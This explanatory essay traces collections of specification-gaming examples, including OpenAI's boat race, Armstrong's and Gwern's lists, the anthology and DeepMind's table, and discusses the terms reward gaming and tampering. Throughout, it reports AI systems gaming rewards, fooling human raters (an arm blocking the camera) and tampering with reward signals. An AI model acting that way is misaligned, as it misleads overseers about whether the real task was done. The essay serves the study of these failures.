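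They expected these methods to have faults, and described those of the last method in the most detail. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly conclude that driving off the road hardly matters in a setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network inferred the rewards, it might also give high rewards to situations that match no sensible goal.

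Human feedback can be gamed too. Gwern's list includes a case from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which OpenAI also publicized. They trained a simulated robot arm with rewards from a neural network that had learned to predict human ratings. The arm learned to hold itself between the camera and the goal, so that it only looked as though it had reached it.

### What a video can do that a list cannot

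Irpan was annoyed by the boat post when it came out, because its point seemed blindingly obvious. While writing *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he realized he knew of no more compelling video of a misspecified reward. By then people had shown the video in several presentations, and he admitted "begrudgingly" that the post was good.

Anyone can see that a burning boat going round in circles is failing at a race, and one sentence about the targets explains why. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei saying at the time, "I love this boat", because "it explains the safety problem". Clark argued that the boat is no different from a language model whose reward only correlates with being helpful. Teachers also still use the example. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) asks students how human feedback or better reward functions might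 have helped, and what the boat implies for self-driving vehicles.

Even so, some retellings get details wrong. In Clark's 2025 account, the boat bounces off walls to reach one high-score barrel in the middle of the course, but the original post describes three targets in a lagoon. Irpan wrote that the game rewards checkpoints and power-ups that help a boat finish faster, which the post does not mention. Neither mistake changes the lesson, and readers can check the retellings against the video.

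A single case shows little about how common or serious the problem is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* includes the boat in a public catalogue of harms from AI and lists OpenAI as the party harmed, although Amodei and Clark had called the behaviour harmless in a video game. They also wrote that imperfect measures often work well, which a video of one failure cannot show. A list of failures cannot show this either, but it does show that the problem occurs with search programs, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. It can also include attempted remedies that failed, as in the robot arm example.

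A list can also include cases that nobody could film, such as the sorting program that returned nothing. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of DeepMind's table from April 2024, only 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture. But an introduction to a list still needs one vivid case, and Krakovna chose the boat. Kotaku, a games news site, quoted her first post on the list, in which she called the boat "a classic example".

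### Armstrong's six entries

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, had posted his list, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, more than a year before the boat race. The first of its six entries is the Tetris pause.

Two of the others involve rewards that the designers added to speed up learning. Randlov and Alstrom rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its destination, but did not penalize it for moving away. It learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, earning reward on the half of each circle that took it closer. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed next to the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as possible.

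The fourth entry is about Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one by its worth. Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable ideas in the program and entered its own name as their creator.

The remaining two entries describe computer-controlled ships that acquired weapons in the game Elite Dangerous and programs that classified people's gender from photos of their irises. One reader disputed the weapons story. The iris programs may have been detecting mascara, and the same reader objected that this was biased data rather than misbehaviour. The weapons story dates from 2016 and the iris research from 2017, so the 2015 post had at most four of the six entries.

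Readers added more cases in the comments than Armstrong had listed in the post. One described a program that drew up school timetables and had to minimize students' trips between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user had forgotten to enter distances for a cafeteria, so the program treated it as zero distance from everywhere. It sent students between the buildings by way of the cafeteria and counted no trips.

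The users caught that mistake quickly but had more trouble noticing another. Someone had wrongly assigned a music studio to a teacher called Marko, so the program kept the studio empty whenever he was teaching at a school ten kilometres away. If failures like this often go unnoticed, the collections will contain too large a share of ridiculous ones.

Other readers pointed out that people game rules too. One described a government that tried to prevent corruption in public construction by scoring bids with a formula. The formula gave six times as much weight to the penalty a company offered for late work as it gave to the price. Most companies offered about 0.1% of the price per day. One offered 2%, which let it win with an outrageous price, and the reader suspected that it planned to bribe an official not to collect the penalty. Another reader told of Indians who bred cobras to collect a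 British bounty on dead ones, but noted that a similar story about rats in Hanoi is better documented.

Armstrong fixed broken links when readers reported them, but he left these stories in the comments. His post was therefore open to contributions only in a limited sense, since later readers had to search a long discussion for the stories.

### The tank legend and Gwern's list

One of Armstrong's commenters told a story about a neural network that learned to recognize tanks for the military and worked almost perfectly until somebody else tried it. All the photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and the others from different days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Another commenter had heard the story in graduate school and asked for a source. Nobody offered anything better than a video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling a different version, in which a laboratory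 had developed two rolls of film differently.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known by his first name, had also been looking for a source, because a true story of this kind would help explain AI risk. He and several others searched for more than five years and found only people citing one another. The versions differed in the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or a forest.

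The tank story probably began with a question from an audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. By his account, the tanks were in the sunny picture, and he stood up and said that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Gwern connects the talk with L.N. Kanal and N.C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. Their method appears to have removed overall brightness from the images, so Fredkin's explanation probably did not apply. The US Army then classified the project's final reports, which kept the researchers from publishing results that might have countered the rumour. On Gwern's account, people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they took it as fact, then made up the missing details. The link between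 Fredkin's talk and this project is partly guesswork, but the long search for a source is good evidence that the usual version of the story is false.

Gwern thinks people should stop telling the story, even as a useful fiction. He argues that discussions of AI risk already draw too much on fiction, and that a legend cannot show how often biased data causes trouble. Researchers who build tools to detect the problem need real cases to test them on. The story also encourages complacency by making neural networks seem like toys whose failures are easy to spot.

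Gwern also thinks the legend is about the wrong danger. A system that learns from biased data is still trying to do the right task, and its mistakes can provide examples that correct it in the next round of training. If the objective is wrong, the system learns to do the wrong task well, so more data will not help and a better algorithm makes matters worse, as Krakovna and colleagues also argued. He believes wrong objectives are also far more common than serious data bias, because people think about where their data comes from but seldom about what their scoring rule rewards.

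He does not give a count to support this last claim. The idea that biased data corrects itself also depends on somebody noticing the errors. One of Gwern's own examples is a medical network that used markings on X-rays to identify the hospital, an error that could go unnoticed as long as doctors used the network only at the same hospitals. His point about better algorithms is stronger, because it follows from what an objective does. People still often confuse the two problems. For example, the pneumonia case that Gasarch mentioned when praising Krakovna's essay was one of biased data.

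Gwern's "Alternative Examples" are true stories that people can tell instead. He knew of "no particularly comprehensive lists" beyond the anthology, so he invited suggestions. His list has about 28 entries, some with several cases. It includes the boat, the bicycle, the soccer robot and Eurisko, as well as dolphins that were rewarded for finding trash in their tank and learned to manufacture it.

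Most entries name a paper, and several quote it at length. Others have much weaker evidence. For example, Gwern attributes a story about planning a NASA mission to Mars only to an online username. In the story, the planners wanted to maximize the total number of days the crew survived on limited supplies, and the best plan was to kill two-thirds of the crew. Entries with good references can also be inaccurate. Gwern says the bicycle circled the goal, whereas Armstrong says it circled near the start.

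Five entries come from papers dated 2019, after DeepMind's list had appeared:

- Lapuschkin and colleagues found a pinball player that nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch.
- Toromanoff and colleagues described an agent that stayed on the first floor in the game Elevator Action and killed the same enemy over and over.
- Le Paine and colleagues trained an agent that pressed a block against a wall sensor in a way that kept the sensor active after contact ended.
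- Baker and colleagues ran games of hide-and-seek in which the seekers rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter.
- Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of a reward overnight, and their text generator learned to produce obscenities.

Gwern also added newer material to older entries. One addition came from a researcher who told him in 2020 about a network for colouring artwork. The researcher had made the training images by turning colour pictures grey, and the exact shades of grey revealed many of the original colours.

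### Irpan, Olsson and Shane

Irpan wrote his essay to persuade newcomers that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, was much harder than its publicity suggested. He did not intend it as a catalogue, and most of it is about problems other than specification gaming, such as how much practice the systems need. A leading system took about 83 hours of play to reach human level on Atari games that most people pick up within minutes.

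The section on rewards has seven cases, four of them from published work. In one, researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a model to summarize news articles and rewarded it for scoring high on ROUGE, an automatic measure that compares phrases. The model got the best score but wrote broken fragments about a motor race, so Salesforce used a different one.

The other three are the stories that Irpan labels "secondhand accounts". One is about the robot hand that threw its hammer. In another, a coworker's agent had to navigate a room where penalties were plentiful and rewards were hard to reach, but leaving ended the attempt without a penalty. The agent learned to leave at once, because scoring zero was better than risking a negative score by staying. In the third, a friend's simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table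 but hadn't fixed the table in place. The arm knocked the table over, and the point happened to land beside the end of the arm.

Gwern copied all three into his list and kept Irpan's warning that they were secondhand. In June 2018 Irpan added a note asking readers to cite the original papers for his examples, but he names no papers for these three.

The essay also became outdated faster than a list of cases would. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan described, and pointed to methods that learn from human preferences when nobody can write a reward function. The gibberish summaries and the flipped block still illustrate misspecified rewards, and the robot arm in front of the camera shows that learning from human preferences does not eliminate the problem.

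Much less is known about the collection Catherine Olsson kept while she worked at Google, because it was private. DeepMind's table credits her for two entries. One, shared with Armstrong, is Eurisko's self-promoting rule. The other, shared with Gwern, is a simulated four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back, but dropped it into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor with it stuck there. Both cases also appear in public lists, so they don't show what else she had collected.

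Janelle Shane's *When algorithms surprise us* appeared on her humorous blog, AI Weirdness, on 13 April 2018, eleven days after Krakovna announced DeepMind's list. Shane wrote for people who might never read a paper or a forum about AI. The post retells her favourite stories from the anthology with jokes and pictures, and adds the example of an agent that played a learned imitation of the game Doom.

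Shane told the magazine Penumbric that her interest began in 2002 with a lecture at Michigan State University, where Professor Eric Goodman described algorithms that solved problems in strange ways. The idea for the anthology came from the same university. According to Physics World's *Artificial stupidity*, Shane's later book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, has a chapter on training simulated robots to walk, a task at which they are extremely likely to cheat.

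Shane simplified some of the stories. *When algorithms surprise us* says Krcah first measured jumping by the height of the tallest block, though he used the height of the centre of gravity. It also describes the somersaulting pole as a leg kicking in "a sort of robot can-can". Readers still learn that a sensible fix led to a new trick, and Shane recommends the anthology and its references to anyone who wants the details.

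The table compares these collections with the anthology and DeepMind's list.

| Collection | First appeared | Size | Sourcing | Open to submissions | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's list | July 2015 | 6 entries | Papers, news reports and a personal communication | Through comments, mostly not added to the post | At least two later entries and some repaired links |
| OpenAI's boat race | December 2016 | 1 case | First-hand, with video | No | None apparent |
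| Gwern's list | Probably before April 2018 | About 28 entries | Mostly papers, with some online posts | Yes, by an open request for suggestions | Cases from 2019 and 2020 added |
| Irpan's essay | February 2018 | 7 reward failures | 4 published cases and 3 secondhand stories | No | A note in June 2018 |
| Olsson's collection | Probably before April 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Private | Unknown |
| The anthology | March 2018 | 32 stories, 14 of them gaming | Mostly first-hand | One call, before publication | Revised until 2020 |
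| DeepMind's list | April 2018 | 30 entries, later 62 | A source link for each entry | Yes, through a form | Continued after 2018, then slowed |
| Shane's post | April 2018 | 11 cases | Mostly the anthology | No | A later book on AI's oddities |

DeepMind's list was the only one with a standing form for submissions, but it did not keep growing. The copy from April 2024 has 62 examples, about as many as the list had four years earlier, and the newest example is from 2021. That copy may have been out of date.

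## Where DeepMind's entries came from and how well they were checked

Krakovna's table credits whoever supplied each example, so anyone can work out where most of them came from. The copy to count from is in *Specification Gaming Examples*. Its April 2024 date shows only when somebody saved it there. The top line links to a companion list for a related failure, to which DeepMind (2022) invited contributions in October 2022, so the copy was probably downloaded after that. By then the table had apparently gone more than a year without a new case.

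Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a catalogue page from 2026, describes the table as having "hundreds of examples". That is probably a mistake, since the table had around 60 entries in 2020 and has 62 in this copy.

### Eight columns

Each row has a title, a description, a link to a video or picture if there is one, the authors and year, and the original source's name and link. The last two columns give the credit and a link to where the credited person described the example. The row on block stacking, for example, cites the 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues and credits Irpan's essay. A reader can check the summary against the paper and see whose retelling Krakovna worked from.

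Most descriptions are one or two sentences long. In the announcement, as Longterm Wiki preserves it, Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for helping to make them "more structured and informative". Vamplew also supplied a case from his own work with Lego robots in 2004. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to avoid a curve by reversing along the straight part of the track, which it did by alternating left and right turns.

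The two rows on the GenProg repair system each put the evaluation metric on one line and the program's solution on the next, so a reader can easily see how the solution met the metric. Most rows have no such layout, and some never state the objective. According to one of these, an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. A reader can't tell from this what the agent was rewarded for, or why dying early increased its reward.

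About a dozen descriptions are mostly quotations from the original source, which kept some of them free of errors that appear elsewhere. Krakovna wrote in her retrospective that the Qbert agent collected millions of points, but the table quotes the Freiburg team's figure of close to one million. The block-stacking row is not a quotation, but it mentions the height threshold and so avoids the 2020 essay's mistake about the reward.

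Shortening a story could introduce a mistake. The table turns Eurisko's self-promoting rule of thumb into a "game-playing agent" that gains points by claiming authorship of high-value items. Eurisko did play a game, but that story is separate and has its own row. The table also gives Gwern's version, not Armstrong's, of where the bicycle circled.

Some rows leave out how the story ended. Ofria eventually found a rule that worked against his digital organisms, and the anthology describes it. The row stops while the organisms are still getting past his randomized test, which makes the problem look harder to fix than it was.

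### Who supplied the 62 entries

The counts below assign each entry to one source. If Krakovna credits both an earlier collection and someone else, the entry counts towards the collection. Two entries have no credit but cite the anthology as their original source, so they count towards the anthology. The date columns show when each case became public, which may be long before it was added to the table.

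| Credited source | Entries | Public before 2 April 2018 | Public later | Date unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anthology | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gwern | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Armstrong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Irpan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-authors of DeepMind's 2020 essay | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Other named people and sources | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Anonymous submissions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No credit | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
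| Total | 62 | 40 | 18 | 4 |

The four earlier collections account for 28 of the 62 entries (45%) and 24 of the 40 older cases (60%). Janelle Shane shares credit for four of the anthology's entries.

The overlap is larger than the credits show. Krakovna left the credit column blank for the boat, the Tetris pause and the robot arm that blocked the camera, which are all on Gwern's list. She credited the two Qbert bugs to individuals, although the anthology describes both. Counting these five, at least 29 of the 40 older cases appear in another collection.

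The other 11 older cases are a better guide to what the table added. An anonymous contributor sent in one from PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation that Larry Yaeger described in 1994. Staying alive there took energy but giving birth did not, and one species evolved a sedentary life that consisted mostly of mating and then eating the children. Another anonymous submission was about programs that played a strategy game and were more likely to be eliminated if they lost. Several developed ways to crash the game.

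Alex Meiburg contributed two more of the 11, both from Murphy's work on Nintendo games. In Bubble Bobble, the program let its character die on purpose because dying moved the character to its respawn point. When it was about to lose an ice hockey game, it forced a draw by exploiting a bug that made an opposing player disappear. Murphy had published both cases years earlier, but someone still had to find them in a paper and a long video.

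At least ten of the older cases must have been added after the launch, because the table opened with 30 entries and the later copy has 40 cases that were already public when it launched. Some of the additions may have come from the other lists. Others came through the form, including the PolyWorld case, in which a species ate its own children. That case was probably added within months of the launch, since Wired included it in an August 2018 article about the list, which had grown to more than three dozen entries.

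The overlap is much smaller for the 18 cases that became public after the launch. Krakovna credits Gwern with four of them, and a fifth, the pinball player that nudged the table, is also on Gwern's list. Most of the rest came from contributors with no list of their own. One of them, Michael Cohen, sent in a case where a simulated footballer faced a goalkeeper one-on-one and kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the goal open.

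DeepMind's own researchers were another source. Jan Leike, Ramana Kumar and Matthew Rahtz, who co-wrote the 2020 essay with Krakovna and others, together supplied seven entries. Five were Leike's, and four of those concern Atari agents that exploited a learned model of what humans wanted. In Private Eye, for instance, the model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to a suspect's capture but didn't. Rohin Shah supplied three more entries. Shah was at DeepMind by the time of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), but may have submitted them before joining.

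All of these cases were public, so an outsider could have found them, but Krakovna had the advantage of working with people who already knew about them. Other contributors described systems they had built themselves. Jesús Higueras, for example, wanted a simulated creature to stick to the ceiling and scored it by its average height. The creature found a bug in the physics engine that let it snap out of bounds.

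### Clear hacks only

Krakovna's announcement limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and her retrospective also excludes solutions that are merely surprising. A system that did what its designer wanted in an odd way therefore does not qualify.

Several omissions suggest that she applied this rule. The table includes five of Armstrong's six entries but omits the gender classifier that may have been detecting mascara, which is a case of biased data. It also omits the anthology's multiplexer rules, which looked suspicious but turned out to be correct. Irpan's three secondhand stories are missing as well, perhaps because there was no original source to link.

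Krakovna also seems to have removed at least one entry. In *A.I. gone wrong*, a forum thread on the programming humour site The Daily WTF, somebody quoted samples that closely match the table's wording. One was about a skin-lesion classifier that had learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. The later copy has no such row. Removing it would fit the rule if she saw it as another case of biased data.

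But the table still includes neural networks that evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by relying on the alternating order of the examples, and an image classifier that inferred the right labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. Like the lesion program, both scored well by using a clue unrelated to the task, so it is hard to find a principle that includes them and excludes the ruler example.

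DeepMind later made a companion list, linked in the table, for another related failure, which Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. This happens when a system pursues an undesired goal even though the specification is correct. Such cases fall outside Krakovna's rule because the designer's objective has no loophole to exploit.

The table includes the arm with the disabled gripper, though the arm did its intended task. This would be gaming only if the researchers had wanted to see how the arm managed without a gripper, and the row lists no such aim. Krakovna left out the anthology's similar story about an arm with a disabled motor, as well as the giant lens, which is plainly gaming. Her selection from the anthology was therefore incomplete and not entirely consistent.

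The evolved radio fits the rule better. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that a genetic algorithm meant to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which generates a repeating signal, instead produced a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. The output presumably satisfied the fitness function, but the circuit would have been useless in a room without computers. Bird and Layzell were interested in what the result implied about the evolution of new sensors, so whether a case counts as a hack or a discovery can depend on the purpose.

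Adrian Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit is harder to classify. It worked in the laboratory, so it missed its purpose only if Thompson needed it to work elsewhere.

Salimans and Chen trained an agent in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a single human demonstration, and the agent found a way to make a key reappear after collecting it. The row attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. It also includes a note, with a link to a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that the reappearing key may be an intentional feature of the game, in which case the agent was simply playing well.

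Other rows have no clear objective to game. Nobody had given a task to PolyWorld's cannibals, or to the creatures in an evolution game that gained energy by suffocating themselves, a strategy the programmer later removed. If the energy rules counted as the specification, almost any exploit in a simulated world would qualify. Eurisko is a doubtful example for a different reason. The program won a wargame tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by using a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. It gamed the organizers' rules, but its creator, Doug Lenat, presumably wanted it to win.

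At least six of the 62 entries are doubtful: the gripper, Thompson's circuit, the key, the cannibals, the suffocating creatures and the fleets. All six describe something a system evolved, learned or at least worked out for itself, but one other entry does not.

### The superweapons in Elite Dangerous

Elite Dangerous is a multiplayer space game made by Frontier. After an update in 2016, players began to meet computer-controlled ships (NPCs) with weapons that should not have existed, such as a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. Frontier's community manager, Zac Antonaci, blamed a networking issue that had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". He was describing a technical fault, but his wording made it sound as if the AI had taken advantage of it.

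Many journalists read it that way. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* quoted Antonaci but described the AI as "building entirely new WMDs". A headline collected by the AI Incident Database called the AI so clever that it had built weapons that shouldn't exist. The Kotaku UK article cited in Krakovna's table had a headline about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. But the article's opening sentence, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 649*, attributed the weapons to a bug.

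Mark Allen (2016), the programmer responsible, explained the fault to players on Frontier's forum in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon in the game has 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, and a pointer to where those values are stored in memory. Before the update, the pointer always led to values that came with the game. The update introduced modified weapons, so Allen had to let the pointer lead to values that the game assembled as it ran.

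The problem arose because players' machines share the work of running the computer-controlled ships. One machine controls a ship and then hands it over to another, for instance when the first player moves out of range. In some handovers, the pointer ended up at a different weapon's values. Allen attributed this to a specific sequence of events, some performance shortcuts and his own misunderstanding of a networking function. The game's automatic checks missed the error because the pointer still led to a real weapon's values.

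In Allen's example, a railgun's pointer pointed to the values for a slugshot, which fires 12 shots at a time. One part of the game treated the weapon as a slugshot when it calculated ammunition, power and heat, and called for 12 shots. Another part treated it as a railgun and fired 12 railgun shots. On some machines this was only a visual effect, but on others the shots did real damage. Players' own weapons were never affected, because a player's ship does not pass from one machine to another.

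So the ships had not learned anything, and no objective rewarded them for having better weapons. Allen posted the explanation before the permanent fix came out, nearly two years before Krakovna announced her list.

Armstrong nevertheless added the story to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, using a press account in which the AI was "crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended". Krakovna credits Armstrong for the story's row in her table. The row begins with the AI crafting overly powerful weapons, then quotes Antonaci on the networking issue, which gave readers reason to doubt the opening claim.

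Later accounts left out the networking issue, so readers had no hint that the cause was a programming error. Wired's August 2018 article had a sidebar of examples, in which algorithms "exploited flaws in the rules" of the game "to invent powerful new weapons". Wired probably took this from Krakovna's list, since the article was largely about that list. PeerJ's *Algorithms Acting Out* reproduces the sidebar, and whoever shared it on the science publisher's site introduced the examples as "unfettered reward hacking".

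A reader of Armstrong's post corrected the story in a comment. The reader thought it unlikely that Elite Dangerous used reinforcement learning, because game companies want opponents that are fun to fight and can easily make them stronger by cheating. Neither the news coverage nor the forum discussion described the ships as having learned to exploit the bug, and some players called the problem random and fairly rare. The reader then found and quoted Allen's explanation. It is unclear whether the correction came before or after Krakovna copied the story.

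Armstrong left the entry in place, although he replaced its broken link when another reader supplied a newer article. His note in *The many ways AIs behave badly* referred readers to Krakovna's table, which repeated the claim. The correction stayed in the comments under his older post. Krakovna's table had a form for submitting more examples, but its header didn't invite readers to report mistakes.

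The row was still there in the copy from 2022 or later, at least four years after Wired's article and six after Allen's explanation. Krakovna may have removed it since. She was willing to print a doubt beside an example, as she did in the row on the Montezuma's Revenge key, so most likely nobody told her about the error. She could also have caught it without knowing the game's code, because the row includes no objective for the ships to pursue.

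### How much the source links are worth

Following the row's link was enough to find the mistake, since the linked article starts by calling the cause a bug. Gwern found a similar mistake by following a citation. Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote in 2017 that a neural network had seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had accidentally learned to detect snow. Gwern looked up the original paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues explained that they had trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice.

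Many of the table's links lead to research papers, but ten of the 62 entries cite less formal sources. Three cite YouTube videos, and the others cite a tweet, a forum comment, a software bug report, a set of slides, a game developer's blog, a hobby-style project page and Kotaku's article.

The tweet came from somebody using the name Custard Smingleigh, who had connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The network earned reward for speed and lost it when the bumper sensors registered a collision. It learned to drive backwards, because the Roomba has no bumpers on the back. The row includes no supporting video or paper. The example of the classifier that exploited the hard drive comes from the forum comment, which appeared under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.

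Informal sources can still be reliable. In nine of these ten entries, the source appears to be the person who built or ran the system, and the anthology relied on the same kind of testimony. In the superweapons entry, a journalist was describing somebody else's code. A tweet still falls short of the anthology's standard, because no collaborators put their names to the same account and the person tweeting has little to lose by embellishing it.

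Even the column for original sources sometimes cites a retelling. For the vibrating soccer robot, the table cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, the story came from David Andre and Astro Teller, who told it to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Both Eurisko rows link to a 1984 article by the journalist George Johnson, though one lists Lenat as the author.

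The anthology's 14 entries are probably the most reliable part of the table, because researchers who worked on many of those experiments had already checked the stories. The reader who corrected Armstrong's post also looked at his other examples and accepted the four that Krakovna had included. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of the remaining 43 entries. Some came directly from the people who did the work, but for the others a reader has to follow the links or rely on whatever checking Krakovna did in her ten or so hours.

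## The name "specification gaming" and how each collection explained its examples

The collections share many cases, so their compilers disagreed more about what the cases meant than about what happened in them. Karl Sims's toppling creatures are a good case for comparison because they appear in the anthology, on Gwern's list and in DeepMind's table.

### Karl Sims's falling creatures

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, bred simulated animals with an evolutionary algorithm. According to Lehman and colleagues, each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that drove its joints. On land, its fitness was its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some somersaulting to keep going.

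A rough calculation shows why tall bodies scored so well. Suppose a rigid column 20 metres tall topples and lands flat without its base slipping. Its centre moves 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second over ten seconds, a slow walking pace. A column twice as tall averages twice that speed if it lands within the ten seconds. Evolving a taller body is also much easier than evolving coordinated legs.

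Lehman and colleagues presented this as an example of creativity. They defined a creative result as both original and effective, and an unexpected fall that scored well meets that definition. They compared evolution to lawyers, whom people often call creative for finding subtle loopholes. But they also thought the fitness function was at fault. They wrote that evolution often fulfils the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit, and that experimenters overestimate how well a number measures the success they have in mind.

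The diagnosis in OpenAI's post on the boat race also fits Sims's example, which the post does not mention, because average speed was easy to measure but only a stand-in for walking. Amodei and Clark took a sterner view of such behaviour, objecting that it breaks the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. By that standard, the surprise that delighted Lehman and colleagues is a defect. Amodei and Clark also wanted algorithms that don't try to subvert their task, so they did not place all the responsibility on whoever writes the reward.

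Gwern quotes Sims's warning that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy. He concludes from his list that a better algorithm makes a wrong objective more harmful, and that the harm may appear abruptly. The falling creatures don't fit this lesson well. Gwern describes falling over as a local optimum, meaning a solution that beats all similar solutions but not all possible ones. If he is right, a stronger search would eventually have found a creature that ran faster than the others fell, so a better algorithm would have fixed the problem. But if bodies could grow without limit, a stronger search might only have found taller columns. Gwern's lesson holds when the highest-scoring behaviour is one the designer does not want.

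DeepMind's table describes the case in one sentence, preserved in *Specification Gaming Examples*: creatures bred for speed grow really tall and generate high velocities by falling over. The row doesn't state a lesson or mention a fix, although Sims stopped the trick by letting bodies settle before the test began. In a separate experiment, where two creatures competed for a cube, he made taller ones start further away. Readers had to get the lesson from the table's title and the definition in Krakovna's announcement.

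That definition separates the stated objective from the designer's intention, which is close to the anthology's contrast between letter and spirit. Lehman and colleagues revised their text for two years, so some of their wording may be later than Krakovna's, but the idea was not new to her, since Amodei and Clark had already separated the measure from the intention in 2016. Her contribution was to use the definition to decide what belonged on the list, more strictly than the anthology and Gwern's essay had.

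### From "reward gaming" to "specification gaming"

People had several names for the behaviour before 2018. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called it reward hacking in 2016. Gwern introduces his examples with terms such as "reward hacking", "wireheading" and "perverse instantiation", but not "specification gaming".

At DeepMind, the term was "reward gaming". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose eight authors included Krakovna, defined it as exploiting an unintended loophole in the reward specification to get more reward than deserved. The paper presents small test worlds, which are grids of at most ten by ten cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a reward function, whose output the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers actually want. The paper calls a world a specification problem if the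 two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical but something else makes the task hard, such as a difference between the training and test worlds.

One of these worlds is a small version of OpenAI's boat race. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and its performance is its clockwise progress minus any anticlockwise movement. An agent that keeps stepping on and off one arrow tile enters it on every second move. In an episode of 100 moves, it collects 150 points from the arrow, as many as it would get by driving laps, but its performance is about zero.

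In another world, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues questioned their own test, asking how an agent could know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once, when nothing in the reward distinguishes the two. They wrote that an agent would ideally infer its designers' intentions charitably. On the specification problems, the two standard learning agents they trained did quite well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure. They had expected this because neither agent had a way to work out what the designers wanted.

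The name "specification gaming" looks like a combination of "specification problem" and "reward gaming". Krakovna's announcement does not explain the choice, but a name broader than "reward gaming" suited the material, because evolutionary algorithms have fitness functions instead of rewards and Murphy's Tetris program had neither. Krakovna grouped agents that hack their reward with evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function, and admitted the category was somewhat vague.

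### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

"Reward gaming" remained in use as a narrower term, which Krakovna contrasted with reward tampering in her 2019 retrospective. Gaming exploits what she called the design specification, which is the reward function someone chose, while tampering exploits the implementation specification, which is that function as it actually runs.

This is why she counted OpenAI's boat as gaming and the Qbert agent as tampering. The boat collected points according to the game's rules. Lehman and colleagues report that Qbert's counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. Presumably nobody had decided that a player should earn points this way, and fixing the bug could have restored the intended scoring.

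*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* connects such failures to Goodhart's law, the more general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimizes for it. Gaming exploits a poor match between the measure and the goal, whereas tampering can damage a match that was good. For example, an agent rewarded for delivering diamonds might tamper with the reward function so that it gives reward for rocks. The agent's reward would go up, but it would deliver no more diamonds.

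In 2019 Krakovna knew of no real agent that had gained control of its reward channel, probably because agents then had too few actions available. She considered gaining such control different in kind from exploiting a bug. Her own table includes a near-counterexample, the GenProg program that deleted its answer files.

The boundary between gaming and tampering was never quite settled. Leike and colleagues had classed the tomato bucket example as reward gaming, although it looks more like tampering because the agent interferes with the observation that determines its reward. The 2020 essay then defined tampering more narrowly, which moved Qbert from tampering to gaming.

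### When ingenuity is welcome

Krakovna and colleagues gave the term its fullest explanation in that 2020 essay. They argued that specification gaming can be a good sign to researchers who develop learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve its specified objective. For people who want Lego blocks stacked, the same ingenuity is a problem. They blamed the specification rather than the algorithm, whereas Amodei and Clark wanted to change both.

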